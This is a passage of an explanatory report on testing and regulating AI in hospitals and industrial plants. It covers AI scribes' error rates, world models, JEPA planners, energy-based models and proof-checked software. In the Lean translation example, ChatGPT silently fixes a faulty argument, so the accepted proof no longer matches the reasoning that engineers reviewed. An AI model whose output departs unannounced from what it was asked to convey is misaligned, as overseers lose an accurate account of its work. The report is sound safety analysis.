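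A buyer could have challenged the number without access to the software. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, someone has to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. If another model checked the summaries, the buyer would need to know how many severe errors that model misses.

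The rate also means little without its unit. If it is per statement, and a summary contains 60 statements, as Mount Sinai's did on average, about one summary in 1,700 could contain a severe hallucination. Whether a hallucination is "severe" also depends on who judges it, as the radiologists' disagreement over high-risk answers showed.

Pieces denied breaking the law, and no court decided whether its figure was false. The settlement required the company to explain what any accuracy measure in its advertising means and how it calculates that measure, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. A hospital can ask every vendor for the same information before signing a contract.

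### Reporting errors after release

Even a fair test will miss rare errors, so hospitals also need to learn from one another's incidents. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, extended its reporting network so that healthcare providers can report AI-related errors and risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

Shared reports can reveal a pattern that no single hospital would recognise. One hospital may dismiss a scribe's confusion of two similar drug names as a fluke, but five reports from five hospitals suggest a fault in the product. The reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many notes the scribe wrote correctly or how many errors went unnoticed. A product with many reports may just have many careful users. Hospitals still need to audit random samples of notes to estimate the error rate.

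### Lighter or stricter approval

Supporters of lighter rules argue mainly that regulation delays useful tools. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that the January revisions were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the British industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's guidance. NHS England expects scribes to free clinicians' time for more appointments, so patients would also lose out if the tools were delayed.

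Doctors' organisations have argued for stricter rules. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that AI scribes do more than transcribe, because they select what is important enough to include in a summary. The College adds that similar products may face different rules depending on how their makers market them, that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors, and that a serious failure could lead to harsher restrictions later. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that some doctors and patient advocates object that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

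The College supports ambitious uses of AI such as scribes that work within the patient's record and help doctors order the right tests. It fears that light regulation will leave hospitals with a collection of tools that can't do this.

Much of the dispute over scribes depends on the second claim in the practice's safety case, that clinicians reliably correct the drafts. If they do, a scribe is close to a typing aid, and approval as a device would add cost for little benefit. If they miss half of the major errors, the software is in effect writing part of the record, and it makes little sense to regulate it less than a product that suggests a diagnosis. The experiments on automation bias support stricter regulation, but nobody has measured how often clinicians catch scribes' errors in ordinary clinics well enough to settle the question. A regulator could require that measurement without requiring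 full device approval.

Approval before release is also a poor fit for software that changes every month. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that a British call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that current regulation is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so this isn't a representative survey of the profession.

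The National Commission that issued the call has since recommended a middle course, with staged authorisation for new AI models. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares this to British learner drivers' L-plates. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The government and the MHRA have yet to decide which recommendations to adopt. The monitoring proposal covers medical devices, so it wouldn't apply to scribes that only summarise unless the MHRA changed their status again.

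## The argument for world models

Safety cases, audits and shutdown systems limit the damage from the mistakes an AI will make. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, blames many of those mistakes on the type of model. Its founders believe that world models could act on equipment and patients more safely than LLMs can.

### The founders' case

LeCun argues that sensor data is harder to predict than text. Text consists of a limited set of symbols, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next one, whereas cameras and other sensors produce a continuous, noisy stream, much of which nobody can predict. For example, when a hand lets go of a balanced pen, anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction, so a model trained to predict every pixel of the next video frame cannot succeed. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview by Gamble, whose firm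 has invested in AMI, LeCun says that he spent ten years failing at this before he changed his approach. AMI's models instead predict an abstract summary of the scene that leaves out the unpredictable details.

LeCun also argues that an intelligent system has to predict the consequences of its actions, and that LLMs are "completely incapable of doing this". AMI Labs says that a system with such predictions can plan a series of actions subject to safety guardrails. LeCun's examples include running a chemical process and planning treatment to control a patient's blood sugar. He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks LLMs work well because most of the reasoning is manipulating symbols.

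"Completely incapable" is too strong. In the OperAItor experiment, with only a basic check on its commands, GPT-5 nano halved the number of stops in a simulated plant, so it almost certainly often chose actions that had useful effects. Simulating each proposal first reduced the stops further, which supports the weaker claim that prediction helps, though written rules did equally well.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the two optic nerves together carry two million bytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large LLM. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made a similar comparison on stage in Paris in July 2026. For a plant, though, the content of the data matters more than the amount. A plant that has run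 safely for 20 years has a large archive of sensor readings but perhaps no record of a runaway reaction, so the archive provides the least evidence about the event that is most important to predict.

LeCun acknowledges in AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) that the term "world model" is becoming a buzzword. He uses it to mean something that lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions. By that definition, the predictive controllers in refineries and insulin pumps already contain world models, usually simple ones that engineers can inspect. AMI aims to learn much richer models from raw sensor data.

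### Nabla's interest

AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, came from Nabla, whose AI scribe is used by more than 150 health systems and other healthcare providers. His work there led him to conclude, like LeCun, that LLMs have fundamental limitations, according to ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026).

Nabla (2025) announced an exclusive partnership that gives it first access to AMI's technology. LeBrun stepped down as Nabla's chief executive to run AMI, and became Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist. LeCun was one of Nabla's first investors, so neither company's praise for the other is independent.

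Nabla says the limits of LLMs include hallucinations, unpredictable reasoning and poor handling of continuous data, such as vital signs. It expects world models to provide "deterministic, auditable decision-making" and to make Nabla the first company with "FDA-certifiable" AI agents in healthcare. Determinism makes an error easier to reproduce but no less likely, and hospitals can already set LLMs to give the same output for the same input.

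LeBrun told Axios (2026) that the two companies want to take scribes from assisting clinicians to full automation. Two months later, Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026), in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*, described systems that support complex care under "strong human oversight". A hospital would need to know which of these it was buying. In the general practice's safety case for its scribe, the GP was supposed to correct 80% of the major errors, and full automation would remove that step.

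A world model would not necessarily stop hallucinations in clinical notes either. Nabla expects it to complement LLMs, and LeCun says language will serve as an interface to the system that does the thinking. Even if the planning system correctly recommends methotrexate once a week, an LLM that writes the patient's instructions can still write "daily".

### Do errors multiply with length?

In talks, LeCun has also made a mathematical argument against LLMs. Let e be the probability that any one token (a fragment of text) takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

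P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, P is 37% for n = 100 tokens and less than 1% for n = 500. By this argument, an LLM that writes at length is almost certain to make an error.

The arithmetic is right, but the value of 0.01 for e is only an assumption. The GPT-4 notes that Asgari and colleagues checked had 29 sentences on average, or perhaps 500 tokens. If e were 0.01, almost every note would contain a false statement. But the researchers found 191 hallucinations in 450 notes, so at least 259 notes, or 58%, had none. For a 500-token note, that corresponds to an e of about 0.001 at most. An omission involves no wrong token, so the formula also ignores omissions, which were more common than hallucinations in those notes.

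The formula also assumes that each token is equally likely to be wrong, whether or not earlier tokens were wrong. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, a note that names the wrong drug may also give the wrong dose and side effects. If one token in 100 is wrong on average, but the errors come in groups of ten, then only one in ten 100-token answers contains errors, and 90% are correct instead of the 37% the formula gives.

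LeCun's formula also treats every error as permanent. If a model found and fixed nine in ten of its errors before finishing, e would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, and 90% of 100-token answers would be correct. Models that reason step by step sometimes correct themselves, but a hospital can't count on it. In the OperAItor experiment, having the LLM review its own proposals didn't help.

An external check can help more. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being correct, and a perfect test recognises a correct one, five independent attempts will include a correct answer 90% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real attempts are not fully independent and real tests make mistakes. When Chen and colleagues had LLMs write five controller programs and choose among them with their own tests, the success rate rose from 75% to 83%, compared with the 99.9% that independent attempts and perfect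 tests would have achieved.

So the formula is a fair warning about long chains of unchecked steps, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't write long, correct answers. It also applies to world models. To plan ten steps ahead, a world model feeds each prediction into the next, and *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), which LeCun co-wrote at Meta, acknowledges that accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. The usual remedy, as in model predictive control, is to measure the result of each step and plan again. That is an external check too, and an LLM agent with access to the sensors could use it.

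### How JEPA works

LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in 2022. V-JEPA 2 applies it to video, and its training repeats these steps:

1. The software divides a video into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, called a representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives this representation and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the representation of what is hidden.
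4. Another encoder processes the complete video and produces the representation that the predictor should have given.
5. The software adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to make the two representations more alike.

If x is the visible part of the video, y the whole of it, and Δ the positions of the hidden blocks, training minimises:

loss = |P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)|

P is the predictor, E and Ē are the two encoders, and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences over the hidden blocks. Because the loss compares representations, not pixels, the model can ignore the exact position of each leaf on a tree and still achieve a low loss.

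This allows a failure known as collapse. If both encoders output zeros for every video, the predictor can output zeros too, and the loss is 0 even though the model has learned nothing. V-JEPA 2 prevents this by never adjusting the second encoder to reduce the loss. The second encoder's parameters are instead a slowly moving average of the first's, so the two can't easily drift to the trivial answer together.

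*LeWorldModel* (2026) describes other solutions. The model DINO-WM uses an encoder already trained by another method. Another model, PLDM, adds terms to the loss, but it needs seven terms in total, which makes training less stable and harder to tune.

For safety, partial loss of information is more worrying than total collapse, which is easy to notice because it makes the model useless. Training does little to make the encoder keep unpredictable details, even when they are important. For example, a camera pointed at a pump may show steam drifting past, which is unpredictable and irrelevant. It may also show a drip from the pump's seal, which can be just as unpredictable but could be the first sign of a flammable leak. If the encoder discards both, the model will predict the rest of the scene very well but miss the drip.

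### Planning with a guardrail

In LeCun's 2022 design, one module estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts future states, and a cost module scores them. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, an actor module then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost and outputs the first action. LeCun compares this to classical optimal control.

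Some costs are built in permanently, and others depend on the task. A guardrail can be a permanent cost on dangerous states, so that the planner minimises:

total cost = sum over predicted states of (task cost + guardrail cost)

Suppose a planner is choosing how far to raise the feed rate of a reactor that must stay below 160 °C. The task cost is lost production, and the guardrail adds 10 points for each degree above the limit. For brevity, the table scores only the hottest predicted state.

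| Increase in feed | Predicted peak | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 °C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4% | 156 °C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 8% | 164 °C | 2 | 40 | 42 |

The planner chooses 4%. Including the guardrail in the score of every plan has an advantage over telling an LLM to keep the reactor below 160 °C, because an instruction in a prompt only makes some outputs more likely than others. Engineers can change the limit without retraining the model.

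However, a guardrail that only adds a cost can still let the planner choose a plan that it predicts will overheat the reactor. If the guardrail added only half a point per degree, the 8% increase would have a total cost of 2 + 2 = 4, and the planner would choose it to gain production. Engineers can prevent this by setting a hard limit, so that the planner rejects any plan with a predicted peak above 160 °C, as conventional predictive controllers can.

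### V-JEPA 2-AC's robot experiments

The best-known test of planning with a JEPA used robot arms. Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, which shows events but doesn't record anyone's commands. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor that also receives the robot's position and movements. They trained this predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video from a public dataset, including failed attempts. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

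The researchers tried it in two laboratories that weren't in the dataset. The robot had one ordinary camera and a photograph of the desired result. Before each movement, the software generated 800 random candidate movements, predicted the outcome of each, and compared that outcome with the photograph's representation. It then generated new candidates similar to the best ones, for ten rounds in all. The table compares its success rates with those of Octo, a model trained to imitate human operators. Each figure covers 20 trials.

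| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for so little robot data, and they show that planning in representation space can work on real equipment. But a robot that fails to move a cup one time in five isn't ready to handle medicines. Even the perfect score for reaching is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, by the formula for failure-free trials. Oddly, the robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, though the first task includes the second. The photographs of intermediate steps supplied for the pick-and-place tasks may have helped, or the difference may be partly luck.

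Each movement took 16 seconds to plan. A planner that generated video with the Cosmos model took four minutes, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates, so avoiding pixels saved a lot of time. Sixteen seconds would be fast enough for ENEOS's distillation column, where operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, but too slow to control a pressure that can become dangerous in five seconds.

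The system was also sensitive to camera position, because the model had to infer the robot's directions of movement from the image. The researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked well throughout. In a plant, a cleaner could knock the camera out of place.

The experiment didn't test AMI's safety claim, because the planner had no guardrail cost and its only objective was to match the photograph. The researchers capped each movement at about 13 centimetres, but did so because the training data contained few larger movements. The planner also generates its candidates at random, so it isn't deterministic unless someone fixes the random numbers.

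### EchoJEPA and heart ultrasound

The strongest medical evidence for JEPA comes from researchers at hospitals and universities, not from AMI. *EchoJEPA* (Munim, Fallahpour et al., 2026) describes a model trained on 18 million heart ultrasound videos from 300,000 patients. Ultrasound images suit LeCun's argument well because they contain speckle, a random grain that contains no information about the heart's anatomy.

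The researchers tested that argument by training two models with the same design, data and computing power, a JEPA to predict representations and another model to reconstruct pixels. Both estimated the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. The average error was 6.0 percentage points for the JEPA and 8.2 for the pixel model. The JEPA was also 85.5% accurate at identifying which standard view of the heart a video showed, compared with 40.4% for the pixel model.

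The largest version of EchoJEPA did better still and beat two existing models, EchoPrime and PanEcho, at every site.

| Average error (percentage points) | Toronto | Chicago | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoJEPA | 4.26 | 5.44 | 28% |
| EchoPrime | 5.33 | 6.71 | 26% |
| PanEcho | 5.43 | 6.52 | 20% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is less favourable to EchoJEPA. The researchers trained the part that converts its representations into an ejection fraction on patients in Toronto. When they tested it on patients in Chicago, EchoJEPA's error rose by at least as large a proportion as its rivals' did. The paper emphasises a different test, in which artificial shadows and fading increased EchoJEPA's error by only 2.3%, compared with 16.8% for EchoPrime and 3.7% for PanEcho. These distortions evidently don't reproduce everything that changes between hospitals.

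An average error can also hide cases where the error would change a patient's treatment. Doctors often use an ejection fraction of 40% as a threshold when choosing treatment for heart failure. If a patient's true value is 38%, a typical Chicago error could produce a reading of 43% and lead to a different treatment. Munim and colleagues call their models research artefacts that need clinical validation before use.

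EchoJEPA measures hearts and doesn't plan treatment, so it supports only the first half of AMI's case, that predicting representations works well for noisy images. That advantage may matter less in an industrial plant, where a thermometer gives the most important variable as a number with little noise.

### When a guardrail fails to bind

The guardrail in the reactor example, like the limits on the tank, applies only to predictions. If scale in the cooling jacket makes the reactor 5 °C hotter than predicted, the 4% increase takes it to 161 °C without any guardrail penalty. Only protection that measures the actual temperature will respond.

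The model also has to represent the hazard. V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder turns each video frame into about 360,000 numbers, none labelled "leak" or "hand in the machine". To write a guardrail against either, engineers would have to train another program to detect it from those numbers, much as EchoJEPA's developers trained one to estimate the ejection fraction. That program will make its own errors, and it can't detect anything the encoder has discarded. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that nearly every module in the 2022 design is a trained network, except the built-in cost and the actor. Even a perfectly written guardrail therefore depends on the output of trained networks.

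Searching for the best plan makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose a planner scores 8,000 candidates, as V-JEPA 2-AC does for each movement, and 1,000 of them would overheat the reactor. The world model recognises all but one in 1,000 dangerous plans. If its errors are independent, the probability that at least one dangerous plan looks safe is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

A dangerous plan that the world model wrongly rates as safe probably runs the reactor harder than the safe plans, so it has the highest predicted production and the planner picks it. So a model that is wrong about 0.1% of dangerous plans could lead to a dangerous action in most searches. In practice, the model tends to make the same errors about similar plans, which makes a mistake in any one search less likely. But when it does make a mistake, it may rate a whole group of dangerous plans as safe.

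For the same reason, average prediction error is a poor guide to safety. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, tested world models on pushing a T-shaped block. Prediction error correlated poorly with whether the plans succeeded. Success also fell sharply for most models after mild changes to the scene. Adding a few irrelevant squares to the image did little harm, but the harm grew quickly as more were added.

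Other researchers report better results in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026). They corrupted or partly blocked the view of simulated robots that planned with different encoders. With V-JEPA 2.1, the robots completed 83 of 180 attempts, compared with 12 and 1 for two encoders trained in other ways. On a task left out of training, the V-JEPA models kept about nine-tenths of their usual success rate. This is good evidence that JEPA handles bad images better than the alternatives tested. But even with V-JEPA 2.1, the robots failed more than half the time when the images were bad, which matters in a plant because its cameras get dirty.

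### How the developers reply

LeCun argues that the representation drops the noise "so that the prediction can be reliable". This is a good reply to the objection that the world is too messy to predict, but the model can't predict a hazard that the representation has dropped along with the noise.

He also replies that the alternative is worse, saying he can't understand how people can consider building agents that don't predict the consequences of their actions. The objection is reasonable for an LLM agent that sends commands straight to a plant. But engineers can also have a simulation or a fixed rule check the actions an LLM proposes, so the choice isn't only between LLMs and world-model planners.

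Using the world model to check proposed plans, rather than to search through thousands of them, may also be safer, because fewer plans have a chance to score well through the model's mistakes. *CriticJEPA* (2026) makes a similar claim in its subtitle, that world models are better critics than optimizers.

Assran and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors accumulate. To reduce this, they trained V-JEPA 2-AC on two-step as well as single-step predictions and had the robot plan again after every movement. LeCun has since co-written papers on hierarchical planning, in which a system plans in large steps before it fills in the small ones. Planning in large steps requires chaining fewer predictions together.

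His more recent work also qualifies Nabla's claim that world models will enable "what-if" analysis. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a preprint on such questions that Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku published in November 2026. One example is where a boat that drifted off course in an unknown current would have ended up on a different heading in the same current. The preprint argues that a model trained only on what actually happened can't answer this by itself, however much data it has.

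The proposed solution is to infer the current's effect from the observed result, then apply that effect to the other heading. In four physics simulators, this increased the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. If the method works outside simulators, it could help investigators distinguish a bad decision from bad luck, for instance after a patient deteriorates on a particular dose. But the method is valid only under certain physical and mathematical conditions, and a patient's body is far less well understood than a simulated boat.

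### The company's timescale

AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeBrun has said that the company can't release a product in three months because it starts with fundamental research. According to Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*, LeBrun also said that it will take "about one year to get the first things we can use in the product". That would mean early 2027.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that LeCun has indicated there may be no product for about five years. The two estimates are compatible if LeBrun meant a component for a partner such as Nabla and LeCun meant AMI's own product. FutureSearch also ranked AMI last on every measure when it compared new AI laboratories, though its forecaster admits to believing in LLMs.

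A first component would still need testing in its intended use, with as many failure-free trials as a component built on any other architecture. Becher says AMI plans to publish research and open-source tools alongside the products it licenses. Outsiders could then check whether its encoders discard information about hazards, but they would need results from a specific plant or clinic to judge whether the guardrails work there.

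## Energy-based, proof-checked and physics-based systems

LeCun also chairs the technical research board of Logical Intelligence, an AI company that advertises its Kona model with the slogan "Certainty, Not Probability". Other developers rely on mathematical proof or the laws of physics. All these methods can guarantee something, but usually less than a buyer might assume.

### Scoring a whole answer

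An energy-based model gives every candidate answer a number, called its energy, which is low when the answer satisfies the constraints. The software then searches for an answer with low energy.

Suppose that pumps A and B must deliver 10 cubic metres an hour between them, and A must deliver 2 more than B. If a and b are their flows, a suitable energy is:

E = (a + b − 10)² + (a − b − 2)²

E is 0 only if both rules hold. A first guess of 8 for each pump gives E = 36 + 4 = 40. There, the slope of E is 8 with respect to a and 16 with respect to b, so lowering either flow reduces E. If the software subtracts a quarter of each slope from the corresponding flow, it reaches a = 6 and b = 4, where E is 0.

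A program that solved a + b = 10 and a − b = 2 by writing one number at a time would get stuck if it started with a = 8, because the first equation would then require b = 2 and the second b = 6. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) makes much the same argument against LLMs, which cannot easily revise what they have already written. An LLM that reasons step by step can avoid this problem by solving the equations before it answers. The company also claims that its energy-based model, Kona, can score unfinished answers and locate the part that breaks a rule, which would help with long plans.

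### Kona's Sudoku test

A person wrote the energy function in the pump example, but Kona learns its own. Logical Intelligence's main published test of Kona uses Sudoku. According to the company's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026), Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles in an average of 0.3 seconds. Five LLMs from late 2025 solved 2% overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%.

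The company had stopped the LLMs from running code, because they could have written a simple program that solves Sudokus by trial and error. This is fair in a comparison of architectures, but a plant operator has no reason to forbid such programs. The company also argues that an architecture that can't handle Sudoku won't be able to supervise industrial control systems, but ENEOS's controller, which was trained to set two valves and presumably can't solve Sudokus, has run a distillation column for more than four years.

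Kona failed on about one puzzle in 26, which is hard to reconcile with "certainty". If this were a rate of failure on demand, it would fall in SIL 1, the least strict safety integrity level.

Logical Intelligence ran this test itself. In outside research on the general method, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues report in *Energy-Based Reasoners* that a small academic model reached 99.9% accuracy on a set of very hard Sudokus, but they didn't test Kona. In January 2026, Logical Intelligence announced that Kona would enter pilot programmes with energy, manufacturing and semiconductor companies that quarter. A plant owner would learn much more from measured results of those pilots than from Sudoku results.

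### Why a low score is not proof

Suppose pump B overheats if it delivers less than 4.5 cubic metres an hour, but the energy function doesn't include this rule. No pair of flows satisfies all three rules, so the software should return no answer. Instead it returns 6 and 4, with a perfect score of 0. A learned energy function can have the same gap if the training data contained no overheated pumps.

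The search can also stop too early. The academic model stops when the slope is nearly zero, which shows that small changes to the answer no longer help much, but a very different answer might still be better.

An energy-based search guarantees only that its answer scored well on the model's own scale. That score is learned, so it needs testing like any other prediction before people can trust it, although Logical Intelligence's *Kona 1.0* claims that the model "replaces trust with proof". Users need to trust the model less on Sudoku, because an ordinary program can check a finished grid for repeated digits and reject every wrong answer.

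### Letting a small program check the proof

Proof-checked generation applies the same idea to software and mathematics. A person or a model writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A model then proposes a program and a proof that it meets the specification. A small trusted program called the checker tests every step of the proof, and if a step fails, the model tries again.

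For example, a program might limit the setpoints that an AI sends to a reactor:

- Specification: for every request, the output is at most 160 °C.
- Program: if the request is at most 160, output the request. Otherwise, output 160.
- Proof: in the first case, the output equals a request of at most 160. In the second, it is 160.

If the model forgot the second case, the checker would reject the proof, because nothing in it would cover a request for 170.

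The result can be reliable even if the model fails far more often than it succeeds, because the checker discards the failures. If the checker is correct, extra attempts only use more computing time. In a planner with a learned world model, extra attempts also create more chances to pick a dangerous plan.

Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that works this way in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One part drafts a proof in ordinary language and breaks it into small claims. Another searches for Lean steps that prove each claim, and the system revises the claims it can't prove. Aristotle solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its informal draft for one problem confused different kinds of decreasing sequence, but it corrected the mistake while writing the formal proof.

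Logical Intelligence has a similar system, Aleph, which can call on Kona, LLMs and other tools. Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that Aleph proved 668 of 672 university-level competition problems and scored 94% on a test of software verification, compared with 69% for Aristotle. The company also says that Verina's creators confirmed Aleph's perfect score on that benchmark. Outsiders can recheck such results by running the proofs through the checker, but the results don't show how reliable Kona is on its own.

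### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A checked proof guarantees that the program meets its specification for every input, provided that the checker and its basic assumptions are sound. It doesn't cover mistakes in the specification. If a new raw material starts to decompose at 150 °C, the setpoint program can still send the reactor to 160 °C, and its proof remains correct. A program that always outputs 20 °C also meets the specification, although it would stop production. Prescribing software could have a valid proof that it never exceeds the maximum single dose of methotrexate and still prescribe that dose every day.

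A formal statement can differ from the intended one in ways that are hard to notice. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists common examples, including that subtraction of whole numbers in Lean stops at zero unless the author chooses a type that allows negatives. Suppose an engineer requires that "160 minus the temperature" be at least 0. At 200 °C, Lean calculates 0 instead of −40, so the requirement holds at every temperature.

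Wrong specifications are common even for short programs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with specifications written by people. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted all the findings. Another 13 tasks had ambiguous descriptions. Engineers would presumably review a reactor's specification more carefully than a benchmark's, but a reactor is also far more complicated than a short program.

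Proof software can find some of these errors itself. Aristotle found four false exercises in a mathematics textbook and gave a counterexample to each. On Verina, Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the system proved 160 of the 189 specifications correct and 23 false. But proof software can't detect when a true statement is the wrong one to prove, as with the 160 °C limit.

This happened in mathematics in November 2025, when Aristotle proved a version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out a key condition, so Aristotle had solved an easier problem, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had asked for somebody to confirm the formal statement before people got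 excited.

A plain-language explanation may not match the proof either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for a true statement and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. ChatGPT corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. A safety engineer who read only the English version could therefore approve faulty reasoning because the Lean proof passed.

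### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a program doesn't show what happens to the reactor. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend the guarantee to the physical world with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

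For the tank that must not overfill, the world model could allow any outflow between 0.4 and 0.5 cubic metres a minute. The specification would require the level to stay below 4 metres, and the verifier would have to show this for every outflow in the range. A control barrier function can serve as the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence, an argument also made in the 1993 papers on software reliability. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is more encouraging for plants, where engineers understand much of the physics, than for medicine, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define formally.

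The guarantee also applies only within the world model:

probability of an accident ≤ proven limit + probability that the model is wrong

If the verifier proves that the chance of failure is at most 1 in 100,000 a year, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model leaves out something important, the total chance of failure could be just over 1 in 100. To claim a much lower figure, engineers need strong evidence that the model is complete, which again raises the problem of how much testing can establish.

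### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started. The programme was originally meant to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in physical systems. In November 2025, ARIA announced that it would stop funding specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving faster than expected (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof.

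The practical demonstrations have changed too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled a planned second call for physical applications and now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Projects from the first call, including one on drug supply chains, will continue to their planned end. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current plan, lists industrial process control and medical triage as possible applications. But the programme ends in late 2027, so it may not provide much evidence about either.

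Ammann, who now directs the programme, expects AI to do more of the work of finding proofs. People would then have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because a mistake there would undermine everything else. She also wants software that monitors the real system and warns when observations stop matching the model.

### Building in the laws of physics

A world model of a plant can start from laws that engineers already trust. The tank has a floor area of 2 square metres. If the inflow is 0.9 cubic metres a minute and the outflow is 0.5, the level must rise by 0.2 metres a minute. A model fitted only to noisy data might predict 0.3, which would require water to appear from nowhere. Developers can discourage this by adding a penalty during training:

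loss = (prediction error)² + λ × (unexplained water)²

A larger λ makes the model's predictions follow the law more closely, but they can still violate it slightly. In a stricter design, the model learns only the outflow, and ordinary arithmetic calculates the level from the water balance, so water is conserved even if the predicted outflow is wrong.

The prediction can still be wrong. If a deposit cuts the outflow to 0.4 again, the prediction is 25 centimetres too low after five minutes, even though it accounts for all the liquid. Predictions are guaranteed to obey the chosen law, but the guarantee does not cover deposits, leaks or faulty sensors.

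A simulator can also supply cases that rarely occur in real plants. IBM's *Beyond language* describes software that generates thousands of simulated histories of industrial equipment. Models trained on these histories learn how the equipment changes over time and compare possible maintenance decisions before anyone acts, but they also reproduce the simulator's errors.

IBM uses these models for forecasting and LLMs to read manuals, organise maintenance records and write explanations. Anuradha Bhamidipaty, an IBM engineer, argues that an invented equipment state that leads to a real intervention is a different kind of problem from the inconvenience of an invented reference in a summary. Separating the tasks is sensible, but it doesn't remove all the risk from LLM errors. If the LLM gets a temperature limit wrong, as in the alarm example, a dangerous temperature can look safe even when the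 forecast is perfect.

IBM's main industrial example is Sund & Bælt, a Danish company that manages large bridges and other infrastructure. IBM says its system streamlined inspections and helped the company predict maintenance needs, but gives no figures for accuracy or failures avoided. A buyer would need to know how often the forecasts were right, compared with those of the old method. Better measurements exist for simpler predictive controllers, such as those in the insulin trials. These results suggest that prediction can help, but they are not evidence that IBM's models work.

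### A setpoint and a symptom

All of these methods need someone to define a good result, with a formula or examples. That is much easier for a controller holding a reactor at its setpoint than for a chatbot answering a patient's question about a headache.

| Method | Needed for the setpoint | Needed for the headache |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based | A score based on temperatures and flows | A score for free text, learned from people's judgments |
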